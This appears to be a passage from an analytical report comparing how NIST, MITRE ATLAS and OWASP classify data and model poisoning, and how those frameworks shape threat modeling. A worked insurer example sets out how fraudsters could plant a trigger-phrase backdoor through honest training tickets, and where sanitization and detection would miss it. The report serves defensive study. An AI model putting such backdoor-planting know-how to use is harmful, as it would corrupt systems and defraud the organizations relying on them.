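| Fine-tuning data containing the false refund policy | .024 | T0020 (Realized) | LLM05:2026 |

### One term or two?

Some people count nearly all such tampering as data poisoning. Vectra AI, for example, defines data poisoning as corrupting the data that a model "learns from or retrieves", including retrieval indexes and the context that agents get from tools.

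The best argument for the broad term is that the same precautions help in both cases. For training datasets, MITRE advises recording where the data came from and every change to it. For agents' memory, it advises recording the source of each update and keeping earlier versions known to be good. Vectra AI argues that security teams have the most influence over who can write to the data, and less over the poison itself. This fits the refund case, where tighter control of one folder would have prevented both stages. A company that assigned "poisoning" to one team and "prompt injection" to another might guard its training set but leave the help folder open, even though the chatbot's answers from that folder end up in the training set.

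After an attack, though, the two kinds need different responses. For memory, MITRE recommends watching for unusually frequent updates and for entries that an agent repeatedly writes itself, then isolating the suspicious records or restoring earlier ones. For a model, it recommends testing for backdoor triggers and monitoring for drift, meaning gradual changes in the model or its training data. Different people may also have to make the repairs, since a firm that rents its model can delete a bad page in minutes but has to wait for the supplier to retrain the model.

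A wrong label in the log can lead to the wrong fix. If someone logs the contractor's pages as "data poisoning", the team may pay to retrain the model but leave the pages in the folder. The new model will then use those pages and give customers the same 365-day figure as the old one. Logging the fine-tuned error as "prompt injection" may lead the team to delete the pages and close the case with the error still in the model.

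The case for two terms is therefore stronger for incident records. The company can still have one policy on who may write to any data that a model learns from or reads. Vectra AI's definition would suit that policy well, but not a count of incidents.

Memory is the hardest case to classify. An agent may summarize its old notes, act on the summaries and save notes about what it did. If an old note was false, deleting it doesn't remove the error from later notes based on it. PointGuard AI describes a slower version, in which many small changes gradually shift what an agent has stored. The agent's operator may then have to restore the whole memory from before the attack and lose the genuine notes made since, much like going back to an earlier version of a model. For such an incident, a log entry that gives the date of the memory to restore is more useful than either term.

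## How reliable are the published mappings between the frameworks?

So far the spam company has looked up each framework's label separately. It would be quicker to label an attack once and find the other labels in a mapping, a table that pairs the entries of one framework with those of another. Several organizations and researchers publish mappings, which help people find related entries, but none of those below is exact enough to convert one poisoning label into another.

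### The poisoning rows

OWASP's 2026 edition includes its own mapping, Appendix A. Vectra AI reports that the appendix links poisoning to ATLAS only by tactic and doesn't name any techniques. Vectra AI also counts 11 entries related to poisoning in ATLAS edition 2026.07, six of them under Persistence, including those for training data, retrieved documents and agent tools. A link to Persistence wouldn't show which of the six applies.

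Kiribuchi and colleagues published two more detailed tables in June 2025, one for NIST and one for ATLAS. They sort attacks into eleven types of their own and list the matching entries for each. These are their rows for poisoning, with the names that ATLAS used then:

| Type of attack | NIST | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | .012 Clean-label Poisoning, .013 Data Poisoning, .021 Clean-label Backdoor, .023 Backdoor Poisoning, .024 Targeted Poisoning | T0010.002 ML Supply Chain Compromise: Data, T0018.000 Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model, T0020 Poison Training Data, T0031 Erode ML Model Integrity, T0059 Erode Dataset Integrity |
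| Model poisoning | .011, .026 and .051, all called Model Poisoning | T0010.003 ML Supply Chain Compromise: Model, T0018.000 Backdoor ML Model: Poison ML Model, T0019 Publish Poisoned Datasets, T0058 Publish Poisoned Models |

The NIST column is sound. In the ATLAS column, T0018.000 appears in both rows, which is defensible because the entry overlaps with T0020. Listing Publish Poisoned Datasets under model poisoning is harder to justify, since the attacker has tampered with data. It may be there because the victim ends up with a poisoned model, but by that reasoning T0020 would belong in that row too.

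*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes a tool that uses a language model to help draft threat models. The paper includes a table that matches seven ATLAS techniques to four OWASP entries (prompt injection, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and insecure plugin design). The table has no row for poisoning, although the text beside it describes OWASP's Training Data Poisoning. This is probably because the table was limited to techniques specific to language models, of which the paper counts six among the 58 then in ATLAS, whereas poisoned training data can affect any kind of model. A reader who took the table as complete could conclude that ATLAS has nothing on poisoning.

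### Which NIST document?

OWASP advertises that its 2026 edition maps risks to NIST, but the mapping may not include AI 100-2, the NIST taxonomy of attacks that uses numbers like .023. Cyber Security News names two NIST documents in the appendix, AI 600-1 and the AI Risk Management Framework, and both are about how an organization manages the risks of AI. This list may be incomplete, because Cyber Security News names only six outside frameworks while SC Media reports nine. A developer therefore can't count on the appendix to find a NIST poisoning class.

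Other mappings to "NIST" also use different documents. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a PhD thesis, maps data poisoning to controls in SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, such as SI-7, SR-3 and SR-6. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* combines ATLAS with NIST standards to help organizations select controls. *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, an open-source collection of mappings by Guilherme Junior, had files for four NIST publications in April 2026, but again none for AI 100-2.

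These choices make sense for a company that wants to know what defenses to install, but they don't help an analyst who has a NIST attack number and needs the OWASP equivalent. NIST (2025) intends its taxonomy to give other standards a common language, but only the mapping by Kiribuchi and colleagues uses NIST's attack numbers.

### Why the entries don't pair off

Vectra AI quotes OWASP's current entry, LLM05:2026, as applying when "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". Because this wording includes model artifacts, the entry very likely covers PoisonGPT. The wording also means that LLM05 covers at least four NIST classes for generative AI (.013, .023, .024 and .051) and at least two ATLAS techniques (T0020 and T0018.000).

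Even combined, those NIST classes don't match LLM05, because LLM05 also includes an "unsafe process". For example, a faulty script at the spam company might swap the labels on 200 messages. OWASP's wording seems to cover this, but NIST's classes don't, because they describe attacks.

Even OWASP's own lists don't match one-to-one. Its Machine Learning Security Top 10, a draft from 2023, has separate entries for data poisoning and model poisoning, while its list for language models combines them.

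Joining the two tables from Kiribuchi and colleagues by attack type also produces pairs of NIST and ATLAS entries. The data poisoning row has five NIST classes and five ATLAS entries, which makes 25 pairs, and the model poisoning row has three and four, which makes 12 more. Many of these 37 pairs are poor matches. One of them equates .011, in which an attacker ruins a predictive model by tampering with the model, with Publish Poisoned Datasets. Kiribuchi and colleagues claimed only that each entry in a row is related to the type of attack, but merging the tables treats the entries as matches for each other.

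Matching entries by name is no more reliable. Kiribuchi and colleagues put the ATLAS entry RAG Poisoning under prompt injection, in line with NIST's view that poisoning happens during training. Vectra AI's list of ATLAS entries with "poison" or "poisoned" in their names includes RAG Poisoning but omits T0010.002, T0031 and T0059, three of the five entries that Kiribuchi and colleagues give for data poisoning. Both selections are reasonable, but if two companies each used a different one, they would count different incidents as data poisoning.

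The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the OWASP lists each cover "only slices" of the problem, and offers a single taxonomy in their place. If everybody adopted it, mappings would no longer be needed, but until then it also has to be mapped to the other frameworks.

### From NIST to OWASP and back

Suppose the spam company now filters mail with a language model and has logged 20 attacks on it under NIST's numbers. Eight are targeted poisoning (.024), six are backdoors (.023), four are recorded only as data poisoning (.013) and two are altered models (.051). A partner uses OWASP's list, so the company converts the log before sharing it, and all 20 attacks become LLM05:2026.

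A year later the company has lost the original, and a new analyst tries to restore the NIST numbers from the partner's copy. LLM05 could stand for any of the four classes, or even for indirect prompt injection (.015) if somebody had planted false pages in a retrieval index. She chooses .013, Data Poisoning, because its name is the closest.

The log now has 20 cases labelled .013, but only four of them had that number originally. For the 14 targeted attacks and backdoors, the new label is correct but too vague for anyone to tell which attacks had a trigger. For the two altered models, it is wrong, and somebody may spend days inspecting training data that no attacker touched.

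Mapping through ATLAS would have lost less information. The 18 attacks on data would have become T0020 and the two altered models T0018.000, so the analyst could have told the two groups apart when mapping back. She still couldn't have separated the backdoors from the targeted attacks unless somebody had also recorded the use of a trigger (T0043.004).

A better mapping wouldn't have restored the information missing from the partner's copy, because the OWASP label doesn't contain it. The company should have kept the NIST number next to the OWASP one.

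### Editions that drift apart

Even a careful mapping becomes outdated when one of its frameworks changes. NIST's taxonomy has kept the same numbering since March 2025, but MITRE releases a new edition of ATLAS about once a month, according to Vectra AI.

The ATLAS table from June 2025 is partly out of date, though the NIST numbers are still current. T0019 and T0058 no longer exist because MITRE merged them into T0115 in the July 2026 revision. T0018.001 has a new meaning. Kiribuchi and colleagues list it as Inject Payload and match it to code injection, but in edition 2026.07 it is Modify AI Model Architecture, and malware hidden in a model file is T0018.002. Anyone who copies the old row today will record malicious code as a change to a model's architecture.

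MITRE's own websites can also be inconsistent with each other. D3FEND, its catalog of defensive techniques, also has pages for the attacks in ATLAS. On August 24, 2026, its page for T0020 still had the name and description that MITRE had replaced in the ATLAS edition dated July 31. D3FEND also still had a page for the retired T0019, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, with no sign that the technique had been withdrawn. The delay was short, since Vectra AI dates the new edition's public release to August 7, and MITRE may have updated the pages since. A bigger problem was that neither page listed any defenses. D3FEND connects attacks to defenses through "artifacts", the digital objects that both involve, and it listed none for either technique.

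Academic work is often slower to reflect new editions. Maloyan's thesis, from October 2026, maps data poisoning and backdoors to LLM03 in OWASP's 2023 list, two editions back. This is understandable, since research for a thesis takes years, and the table's title gives the year, so a reader can work out that the current entry is LLM05:2026. But elsewhere the thesis refers to "LLM03 in OWASP" without a year, and a reader who checks the 2026 list will find that LLM03 is now excessive agency.

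Software can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Guilherme Junior's collection includes a package that lets programs look up OWASP entries by short identifiers, such as LLM01. In April 2026 the package used OWASP's 2025 list, in which LLM04 is poisoning. If a later version switches to the 2026 list and keeps the short identifiers, a program that looks up LLM04 will get the supply chain entry without an error.

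### What makes a mapping dependable

A mapping should give the edition of each framework and say how each pair of entries is related. Two entries are equal if every attack that fits one also fits the other. If one entry covers everything in the other and more, it is broader and the other is narrower. Two entries overlap if they share some attacks but each also covers attacks the other doesn't. Kiribuchi and colleagues don't state these relations in their tables, and neither does Maloyan.

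For the attack on Marlow Paper and the false refund pages, the spam company could write its own:

| NIST class (March 2025) | Relation | Other entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| .024 Targeted Poisoning | Narrower than | LLM05:2026 | LLM05 also covers backdoors, general damage and altered models |
| .024 Targeted Poisoning | Narrower than | T0020 (2026.07) | T0020 lists targeted errors as one of several results |
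| .024 Targeted Poisoning | Overlaps with | T0010.002 (2026.07) | An outside labeler who relabels Marlow's mail fits both, an employee who does so fits only .024, and a purchased dataset that carries malware fits only T0010.002 |
| .015 Indirect Prompt Injection | Broader than | T0070 (2026.07) | .015 also covers planted memories and tool responses |

The last column lets a reader disagree with a pairing. Jedrzejewski and colleagues match an ATLAS technique for extracting a model's hidden instructions to OWASP's Insecure Output Handling. Maloyan summarizes that OWASP entry as a failure to check a model's output before passing it to other systems. The match might be a mistake, or Jedrzejewski and colleagues might have meant that checking the output would catch the leaked instructions, but a reader can't tell which without a stated reason.

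A mapping also needs a way to record that an entry has no counterpart. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, checked 52 ATLAS case studies against the OWASP Top 10 and found substantial but uneven agreement. One gap was that OWASP's categories don't capture attackers' preparations. Writing "none" next to the spammer's purchase of an expired domain, for example, is more useful than choosing the nearest OWASP entry. Their result may change as ATLAS grows; edition 2026.07 has 68 case studies.

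Finally, somebody has to keep the mapping up to date. Guilherme Junior's collection is stronger here than a table in a paper, because it has a named lead, a record of changes, a document on who maintains what, and software that checks its sources every week. It is also a lot to maintain, since the official version released on September 1, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), connects 51 risks to 25 frameworks, or up to 1,275 pairs.

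The collection is also fairly clear about what its links mean. In the April version, every file maps risks to the controls in a framework that address them. That works for a catalog of defenses but fits ATLAS badly, since a technique such as T0020 is a way of poisoning a model, not a control against it.

### The case for loose mappings

Most of these tables do well enough at the simpler job of pointing people to further reading. OWASP's 2025 entry on poisoning introduces its related material with the instruction to "refer to this section for comprehensive information", and one of its references is MITRE's case study of Tay. A developer who follows that link learns how a real attack unfolded. The two entries don't need to have the same scope for this purpose, because the developer reads both and can see where they differ. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide, compares security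 frameworks to a street map and a topographic map of the same area, which people can use together even though their features don't match exactly.

Looser links, such as those to tactics, may also last longer. When MITRE retired T0019, every mapping that named it became outdated, while a link to the Resource Development tactic would still have led to the replacement. This is a fair defense of OWASP's decision to map poisoning to tactics, if durability was the reason. But a technique's tactics can change too, and T0020 seems to have lost Resource Development in the July revision.

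A loose mapping needs to be labeled as one. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal project, has a column of notes on how far to trust each row. According to one note, the mapping is only at the level of broad domains, and the more detailed technique labels come from keyword matching. An analyst who reads that will check the labels before copying them into a log, and software that converts logs automatically should probably leave the labels out.

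## How do the classifications shape threat modeling?

A company that hasn't found any attacks yet can still use the three frameworks to build a threat model. An analyst is likely to focus on somewhat different threats and defenses with each framework, so the choice affects what the company protects and who does the work.

### An insurer's ticket sorter

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort its support tickets. If a ticket describes a small, well-documented claim, the model labels it "fast track" and the insurer pays up to $500 without anybody reading the ticket. Other tickets go to a claims handler or the fraud team.

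The insurer downloads an open-weight language model (one whose developer has published its parameters) and fine-tunes it on 20,000 old tickets that an outside firm has labeled. Every three months it downloads the model again and repeats the fine-tuning with newer tickets.

Threat modeling often starts with a data flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the diagram's four basic elements: external entities (such as customers), processes, data stores and the flows between them. In the insurer's diagram, tickets flow from customers to a ticket database and then to the labeling firm, and the labeled tickets go into a training set. The downloaded model goes into the insurer's model registry. Fine-tuning trains the model on the training set, and the finished model sends fast-track tickets to the payment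 system.

For poisoning, the most useful addition to the diagram is a note on who can write to each store.

| Store | What it holds | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Public model page | The open-weight model | Its publisher, or anyone who takes over the publisher's account |
| Ticket database | Customers' messages | Any customer, and support staff |
| Labeling tool | One label per ticket | Twelve contractors at the outside firm |
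| Training set | 20,000 tickets with labels | Two data engineers |
| Model registry | The download and each fine-tuned version | Four machine learning engineers |

Although only two people can edit the training set, customers and contractors can write to it indirectly, because the insurer copies customers' messages and the contractors' labels into it every three months.

### Three searches of the same diagram

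An analyst using NIST's categories takes each of these people in turn and asks what they want, what they control and what they know.

Customers control the text of their tickets but not the labels, so the analyst would consider clean-label poisoning. Customers also write the tickets the trained model will read. Since a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the later input, a customer is unusually well placed to carry one out.

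Suppose some fraudsters file 60 small, honest claims over a year and end each ticket with "warm regards from sunny Aldermouth". The labeling firm correctly labels all 60 "fast track". If the model learns to associate the phrase with that label, it may also fast-track a false claim that ends the same way. The fraudsters don't have to break into any system, and their 60 tickets are 0.3% of the training set.

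NIST's question about what the attacker knows matters here because the model is public. The fraudsters can download it, fine-tune it on invented tickets and estimate how many they need. They don't know the insurer's training set or final parameters, so their estimate could be wrong.

A contractor can change a ticket's label but not its text. If a repair shop bribed him, he could label every ticket that mentions the shop "fast track", which would be targeted poisoning.

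NIST's categories are less helpful for finding ordinary malware in the model file, a stolen password at the labeling firm or an honest mistake. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, also criticize the 2024 edition of the NIST report for leaving each system's owner to decide which threats matter most.

An analyst using ATLAS goes through the tactics and asks what an attacker might do at each step. Under Reconnaissance, she might remember that the insurer's engineers wrote a blog post naming the model they use. MITRE lists a technique for this, Technical Blogs (T0000.002), and warns that such details can help someone tailor an attack.

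ATLAS also covers the risk from the repeated downloads. In an AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then releases a malicious update. The insurer may have tested its first download carefully but accepted later versions without testing them. Checking that the model is popular isn't enough either, because attackers can build up downloads, stars and a record of legitimate projects to make a component look trustworthy. ATLAS calls this AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111). MITRE grades the rug pull Realized and reputation inflation Demonstrated.

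ATLAS also covers malware and stolen passwords, but its Training Data Poisoning technique (T0020) doesn't distinguish between people who control text and people who control labels. An analyst could assign T0020 to both the ticket database and the labeling tool without noticing that the customers' attack and the contractor's attack need different defenses.

A developer using OWASP's list checks the application against ten risks. Because the poisoning entry (LLM05:2026) includes the words "unsafe process", he should look for accidents, such as a script that shifts the labels by one row and gives every ticket its neighbor's label. Under the supply chain entry (LLM04:2026), he considers whether the insurer has good reason to trust the model's publisher and the labeling firm.

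OWASP's entry on excessive agency (LLM03:2026) may be more valuable than either because it leads the developer to ask why the model can cause a payment without a person's approval. If staff read a random tenth of fast-track tickets before payment, they would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of reading none of 20 false claims. This check works however the poison arrived, but it depends on staff recognizing the false claims they read.

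OWASP's list is weaker on how an attack unfolds. Using it, the developer would probably overlook the blog post and the possibility that accurate tickets could teach the model a misleading rule.

### The defenses each framework offers

NIST gives the most detail on when defenses fail. Vassilev and colleagues describe data sanitization, which removes suspicious examples before training and relies on poisoned examples looking different from the others. They note that sanitization for backdoors works better when an attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and is less effective against stealthy attacks. The fraudsters' tickets are real claims with one odd phrase, so a filter could easily miss them.

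Robust training changes the training method so that a few bad examples have less influence. One version trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes the majority vote of their outputs. Sixty poisoned tickets could affect at most 60 models, so the insurer would need 121 models to guarantee an unaffected majority. Each would train on only about 165 tickets and might sort badly. All 121 would also start from the same downloaded model, so the vote would offer no protection if that model was already poisoned.

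Backdoor detection methods examine either the data or the finished model, for example by trying to reconstruct the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this reconstruction generally assumes a fixed pattern, and triggers based on meaning are harder to find. The phrase about Aldermouth is fixed, but the fraudsters could have used any mention of a houseboat as the trigger, worded differently each time.

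The contractor's attack has no trigger to detect. The NIST report describes targeted poisoning as particularly hard to defend against and suggests protecting the data itself, with access controls and records of where it came from.

MITRE's advice is shorter and closer to a list of tasks. For T0020, MITRE recommends Sanitize Training Data (M0007), Validate AI Model (M0008) and Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005). Sanitizing should happen before training and again whenever a model keeps learning, which suits a company that retrains every three months. MITRE doesn't explain in M0007 how to recognize poisoned data or how often a filter will miss it. The access control entry advises limiting access to training data to approved users, which would keep out an intruder but not the fraudsters, because the insurer itself copies their tickets into the training set.

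Other mitigations in ATLAS suit the downloaded model better. One of them, Verify AI Artifacts (M0014), involves comparing a file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one its publisher provides. The checksums wouldn't match if somebody had altered the model after its release, but they would if the publisher had poisoned the model before computing the checksum or had issued a malicious update with a new checksum. The insurer could guard against such an update by keeping the version it tested until it has repeated the tests on the new one.

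The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* states that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls. That is true if "prescribe" means "require", but ATLAS edition 2026.07 lists 37 mitigations as well as describing attacks.

OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry focuses on suppliers and process. It recommends tracking where data comes from, vetting data vendors, versioning datasets and red-teaming the model. Vetting could help with the labeling firm, but the insurer can't vet every customer the same way.

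These are judgments about the three attacks, not measured success rates:

| Defense | Fraudsters' 60 tickets | Bribed contractor | Poisoned download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sanitization (NIST, M0007) | Likely to miss them | May catch labels that look odd | No help |
| Voting among models (NIST) | Needs very many models | Depends on how many labels he changes | No help |
| Backdoor detection (NIST, M0008) | May find the phrase | No trigger to find | May find a trigger |
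| Access control (M0005) | No help | Little help, since he has permission | No help |
| Checksum (M0014) | No help | No help | Catches changes made after release |
| Supplier vetting (OWASP) | No help | Some help | Some help |
| Provenance records (M0025, OWASP) | Speed up the cleanup | Speed up the cleanup | Speed up the cleanup |

Only the provenance records help with all three, and they mostly help afterwards. If the insurer knows which tickets went into each version of its model, it can work out which versions to withdraw.

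### How a label changes the fix

Suppose an auditor later finds that the model fast-tracked 14 false claims, all ending with the Aldermouth phrase. Four analysts could each choose a defensible label and send the problem to a different team.

| Label | Control it suggests | Likely team | What would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model (T0015) | Filter incoming tickets | Security operations | The filter blocks the phrase, but the backdoor stays in the model |
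| Training Data Poisoning (T0020) | Clean the training set and fine-tune again | Data engineering | The backdoor probably goes, if the team finds enough of the 60 tickets |
| Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) | Replace the downloaded model | Machine learning engineering | The new model learns the phrase from the same tickets |
| Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) | Review the labeling firm | Procurement | The review finds nothing, because the labels were correct |

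The first team can act fastest, and blocking the phrase is a sensible thing to do that afternoon.

An experiment could show whether the second or third label applies. The engineers remove the tickets that contain the phrase from the training set, then fine-tune the same downloaded model on the rest. If the phrase no longer affects the result, the tickets were very likely the cause. If it still does, the downloaded model is the more likely cause.

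MITRE gives each mitigation a category, which threat modelers can use as a first guess at who should do the work. Sanitizing data is "Technical - AI", verifying a checksum is "Technical - Cyber" and controlling access to the training data is "Policy". But Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (M0025) is "Technical - AI", while AI Bill of Materials (M0023), a list of everything used to build a system, is "Policy" even though it can include the same history of each dataset. If an organization assigned work by category, its engineers and compliance office might each assume that the other was keeping those records.

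It is safer to assign each threat to a named person while drawing up the threat model. The insurer would probably find the threat involving customers' tickets hardest to assign, because the support team collects the tickets and the data engineers only copy them.

### FRAME: scoring the attacker's access

Shapira and colleagues turned this kind of analysis into a fixed procedure called FRAME, designed to rank the attacks that one chosen attacker could make on one system. The system's owner answers questions about how easily that attacker could alter the training data, the labels and the model's parameters. Other questions cover how often the owner retrains the model and what feedback the attacker can see. The owner needs to know the system but doesn't have to be an expert in attacks on machine learning.

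The software converts the security answers into numbers from 0 to 1. For each attack, it multiplies the numbers for the conditions relevant to that attack. Suppose a customer scores 0.8 for altering the insurer's training data and 0.1 for altering labels, and the other relevant conditions multiply to 0.5. An attack that needs changed labels scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.04. A clean-label attack doesn't need changed labels, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4.

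FRAME then puts these scores on a logarithmic scale, which narrows the gap between them. If the scores on the list ranged from 0.0001 to 1, the two scores would become about 0.65 and 0.9. Finally, the software calculates a risk score out of 10 from each rescaled score, the attack's success rate in published experiments and the harm the attack could do.

The method divides poisoning much more finely than NIST does. Its list of attacks has 21 kinds of data poisoning against availability alone, while NIST's index has two, Data Poisoning and Clean-label Poisoning. Shapira and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether the attacker knows the model's internals, whether the attacker has the real training data or similar data, and whether feedback comes during training or once the model is in use.

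The fraudsters' attack is closest to the list's entry for a "Black-Box Transferable Backdoor Clean-Label Attack (Using Surrogate Data)". As the name suggests, they don't know the final model, so they practice on a substitute with invented tickets and hope that the result carries over to the real one. An insurer that read this entry would understand why hiding the model's scores from customers might not help much.

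The contractor's attack is harder to score. FRAME has separate questions about altering training data and altering labels, and the score for an ordinary poisoning attack depends on both answers. If the insurer decides that the contractor can't alter the data because he can't edit tickets, the multiplication gives his attack a low score, even though he only needs to change labels. If the insurer counts labels as part of the data, his attack scores much higher.

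The success rates also have limits. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract them from research papers. They checked 50 records by hand, and the average accuracy score was 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications. When no record closely matches a system, the software loosens its criteria and gives the looser matches less weight. A score for a model that sorts insurance tickets could therefore be based partly on experiments with quite different systems.

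The researchers tested FRAME on six systems in use at various organizations, including an email malware classifier and a model that scores product reviews. Each system's developers and researchers answered the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with the top threats. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and rated them as a group. Their average rating for overall accuracy was 9 out of 10.

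The experts' agreement with FRAME's rankings is encouraging, but they saw the rankings before rating them. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had first ranked the threats themselves. The ratings also don't show whether anybody attacked the systems in the predicted ways, or whether the owners prevented any attacks.

In the worked example, the attacker posts product reviews while posing as a buyer. None of the top five threats was poisoning. Two were ways of fooling the finished model, two were ways of slowing it down and one was a way of copying it. This ranking may be right, since posting a cleverly worded review is easier than waiting for a model to train on it. But the researchers kept the owners' answers confidential, so readers can't tell whether poisoning ranked low because the training data was well protected or because of the success rates.

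### ThreMoLIA: drafting a threat model with a language model

Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose a different kind of automation, for applications that contain a language model. Their method, ThreMoLIA, starts with a data flow diagram. The analyst then applies ATLAS, OWASP's list or STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist with six categories, including tampering and denial of service. For each threat that applies, the analyst consults ATLAS for attack descriptions and then for mitigations.

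A language model is meant to do much of this work, using design documents and earlier threat models retrieved from a database. Other software would check the draft and give it a "health score". When developers add a component, the tool would produce a new threat model for people to review. This could help the insurer if it later let the model read photographs of damage, because nobody would have to remember to update the old document.

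The tool could also repeat old mistakes. If none of the insurer's earlier threat models included customers' tickets as a route into the training set, the retrieved examples would lack it too, and the language model might omit it again.

The paper is a plan with one small trial. The researchers described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and requested a threat model, without giving it examples or a database. Its reply referred to OWASP's list and ATLAS, and included questions about whether to analyze the whole system or one component and which framework to use. The questions were reasonable, but the researchers don't report how many threats it found or missed.

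They planned to collect quality measures from earlier research, discuss them with security specialists, and then compare the tool with their industrial partner's existing methods. They also note that there is no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. Without one, it is hard to show that a tool improves on an analyst working manually.

### A trial in a small company

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues come closer to such a comparison. In a July 2026 study, they applied three published methods to one company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. One method, ThreatFinderAI, comes with software and draws on ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange. The other two, the AI-as-a-Service Framework and ADMIn, come without software.

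The researchers compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. Nine of its ten risks applied to the system. The AI-as-a-Service Framework found threats under three of them, and the other two methods found threats under four. All three identified data and model poisoning, but none identified supply chain vulnerabilities, even though the company relied on a language model from an outside supplier.

ATLAS has an entry for supply chain compromise, so an analyst using a method that draws on ATLAS won't necessarily find everything ATLAS contains. The researchers also left a category blank when the match was unclear, which may have lowered the count.

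The agreement on poisoning is less impressive than it looks because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe data poisoning broadly, as injecting malicious or manipulated data into "LLM-based workflows". The company didn't develop its own models, so many of these threats probably involved tampered emails that the model would read while running, which NIST would classify as indirect prompt injection. Under NIST's definition, the methods might have scored lower on poisoning even if they had found the same threats.

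Another limitation is that the trial scores methods against OWASP's list. A method gets no credit for finding a real threat that isn't on the list, so the trial can't show whether any method finds threats that OWASP doesn't cover.

Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated the methods. They preferred ThreatFinderAI on every measure and named data poisoning among the most valuable threats the methods had found. One called it "silent and sneaky". They also asked for checklists, short training sessions and integration with the task-tracking software they already used. The developers hadn't applied the methods themselves, so their answers are first impressions.

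### Evidence of use and evidence of benefit

There is decent evidence that people use the frameworks. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares AI threats with what insurance policies cover, research on AI security has converged on a few catalogs, including OWASP's lists and ATLAS. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining ATLAS with ATT&CK in red-team exercises. For example, a team might use ATLAS to describe a poisoned document that misleads an agent, and ATT&CK to describe the stolen passwords before it and the data theft afterwards.

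MITRE added an AI Red Team mitigation (M0035) to ATLAS in July 2026. MITRE advises teams to write a threat model, use ATLAS to identify likely attacker behavior, and rank possible attacks by likelihood and severity. The next steps are to assign each finding to an owner and retest after the repair. MITRE cites NIST and OWASP documents in the entry, but the NIST document is a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, not its taxonomy of attacks.

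A citation proves only that an author found a framework worth mentioning. An analyst can write "T0020" in a document without protecting the training set, and even a real threat-modeling exercise may produce a report that nobody acts on.

Researchers could get better evidence of benefit by planting ten known weaknesses in the insurer's diagram and giving it to 20 teams, half using a framework and half using only their own experience. They would count the weaknesses and false alarms each team reported, then return six months later to see what the teams had fixed. The trials of FRAME, ThreMoLIA and the small company's system didn't do this. They make it plausible that structured lists help, but they don't show that the lists make systems more secure.

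### Do ready-made lists narrow the search?

Some analysts may do worse with a list because they stop looking for threats when they reach the end of it. Their threat model will probably miss any threat the list omits, and a manager who sees the completed checklist may think the work is finished.

The lists have gaps. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that catalogs of attackers' methods cover only threats from adversaries. They argue that no single framework captures every safety and security concern, and recommend also checking an organization's general duties and each stage of development. Those checks could expose the insurer's slipped row of labels, which can happen without an attacker.

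In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) gathered 93 threats from ATLAS, from a database of AI incidents and from research papers. They report that several were missing from ATLAS, including the theft of commercial language models through repeated queries. That example is questionable, because ATLAS has had an entry for model extraction since 2021. They may mean that MITRE hadn't recorded those particular attacks. They also found that poisoning in federated learning is a prominent threat. This gap in ATLAS is clearer, since neither of its main entries for poisoning mentions federated learning.

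*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* adds that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than future scenarios. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the point is fair because even ATLAS's Feasible grade requires a working attack.

Defenders of lists can reply that lists set a minimum for which threats a team considers. Few people who handle insurance claims would think of the clean-label backdoor on their own, and a team without a specialist could miss poisoning entirely. Even an incomplete list is much better than none for a team like the one at the small company, where one developer admitted that they wouldn't have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services by themselves.

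The reply is convincing as long as people treat the list as a minimum. One way to encourage this is to consult the list late. The insurer's analyst could draw the diagram and talk to the people who work with each store before opening the three frameworks to look for what she has missed.

A claims handler might tell a developer, for instance, that staff can correct the model's labels but rarely do, because their manager counts how many tickets they close. If the insurer later trains on those labels as if people had checked them, the model will learn its own mistakes as correct answers. OWASP's phrase "unsafe process" is broad enough to include this, but a developer would be unlikely to think of it from the phrase alone.
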